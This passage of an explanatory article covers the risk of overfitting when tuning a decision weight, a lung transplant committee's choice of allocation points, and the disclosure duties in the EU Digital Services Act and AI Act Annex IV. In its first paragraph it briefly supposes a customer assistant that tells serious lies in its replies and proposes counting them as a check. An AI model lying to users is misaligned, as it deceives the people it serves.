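Tuning can also mislead unintentionally. If a designer adjusts the weight until decisions follow the rules in 85 per cent of the conflicts in one sample, the weight will partly fit the quirks of that sample. The designer should test the final weight on conflicts not used to choose it, and check a second measure that the designer did not tune for. For the assistant, this could be the number of serious lies in its replies.

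The lung committee avoided a related problem. Two of the proposals it considered would have based type O candidates' points on the urgency points that recipients had at the time. Swanner reports that the committee worried those figures would keep changing and leave it "chasing" solutions. The committee preferred to base the points on the proportion of incompatible donors, which is more stable and is the disadvantage the points are meant to offset.

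### What EU law requires companies to disclose

Two European Union laws require some companies to explain how much the parts of an automated system matter, but neither specifies how to measure this.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems, such as those that order a social media feed, to set out the main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions. These must include the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what a user sees, and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. The most significant criteria are most naturally identified by measured influence, because a criterion with a large weight and almost no spread determines very little. Only the designers can give the reasons. The article does not require platforms to publish numerical weights, and it would apply to the customer assistant only if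 the assistant were part of a platform's recommender system.

Under Annex IV of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must document what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The quoted phrase appears among the design specifications, which suggests that it refers to how important each parameter was designed to be. The annex also requires test reports and the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and possible discriminatory impacts, but it does not explicitly require the measured influence of each parameter. Providers keep this documentation for the authorities and do not have to publish it.

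A company could therefore comply with the wording of Annex IV by stating weights that poorly predict its system's behaviour. An authority that wanted to know which component drives decisions would have to ask explicitly for an influence measure, along with the cases used and the margin of error. A platform that relies on weights alone to list its most significant criteria under the Digital Services Act risks naming the wrong ones.
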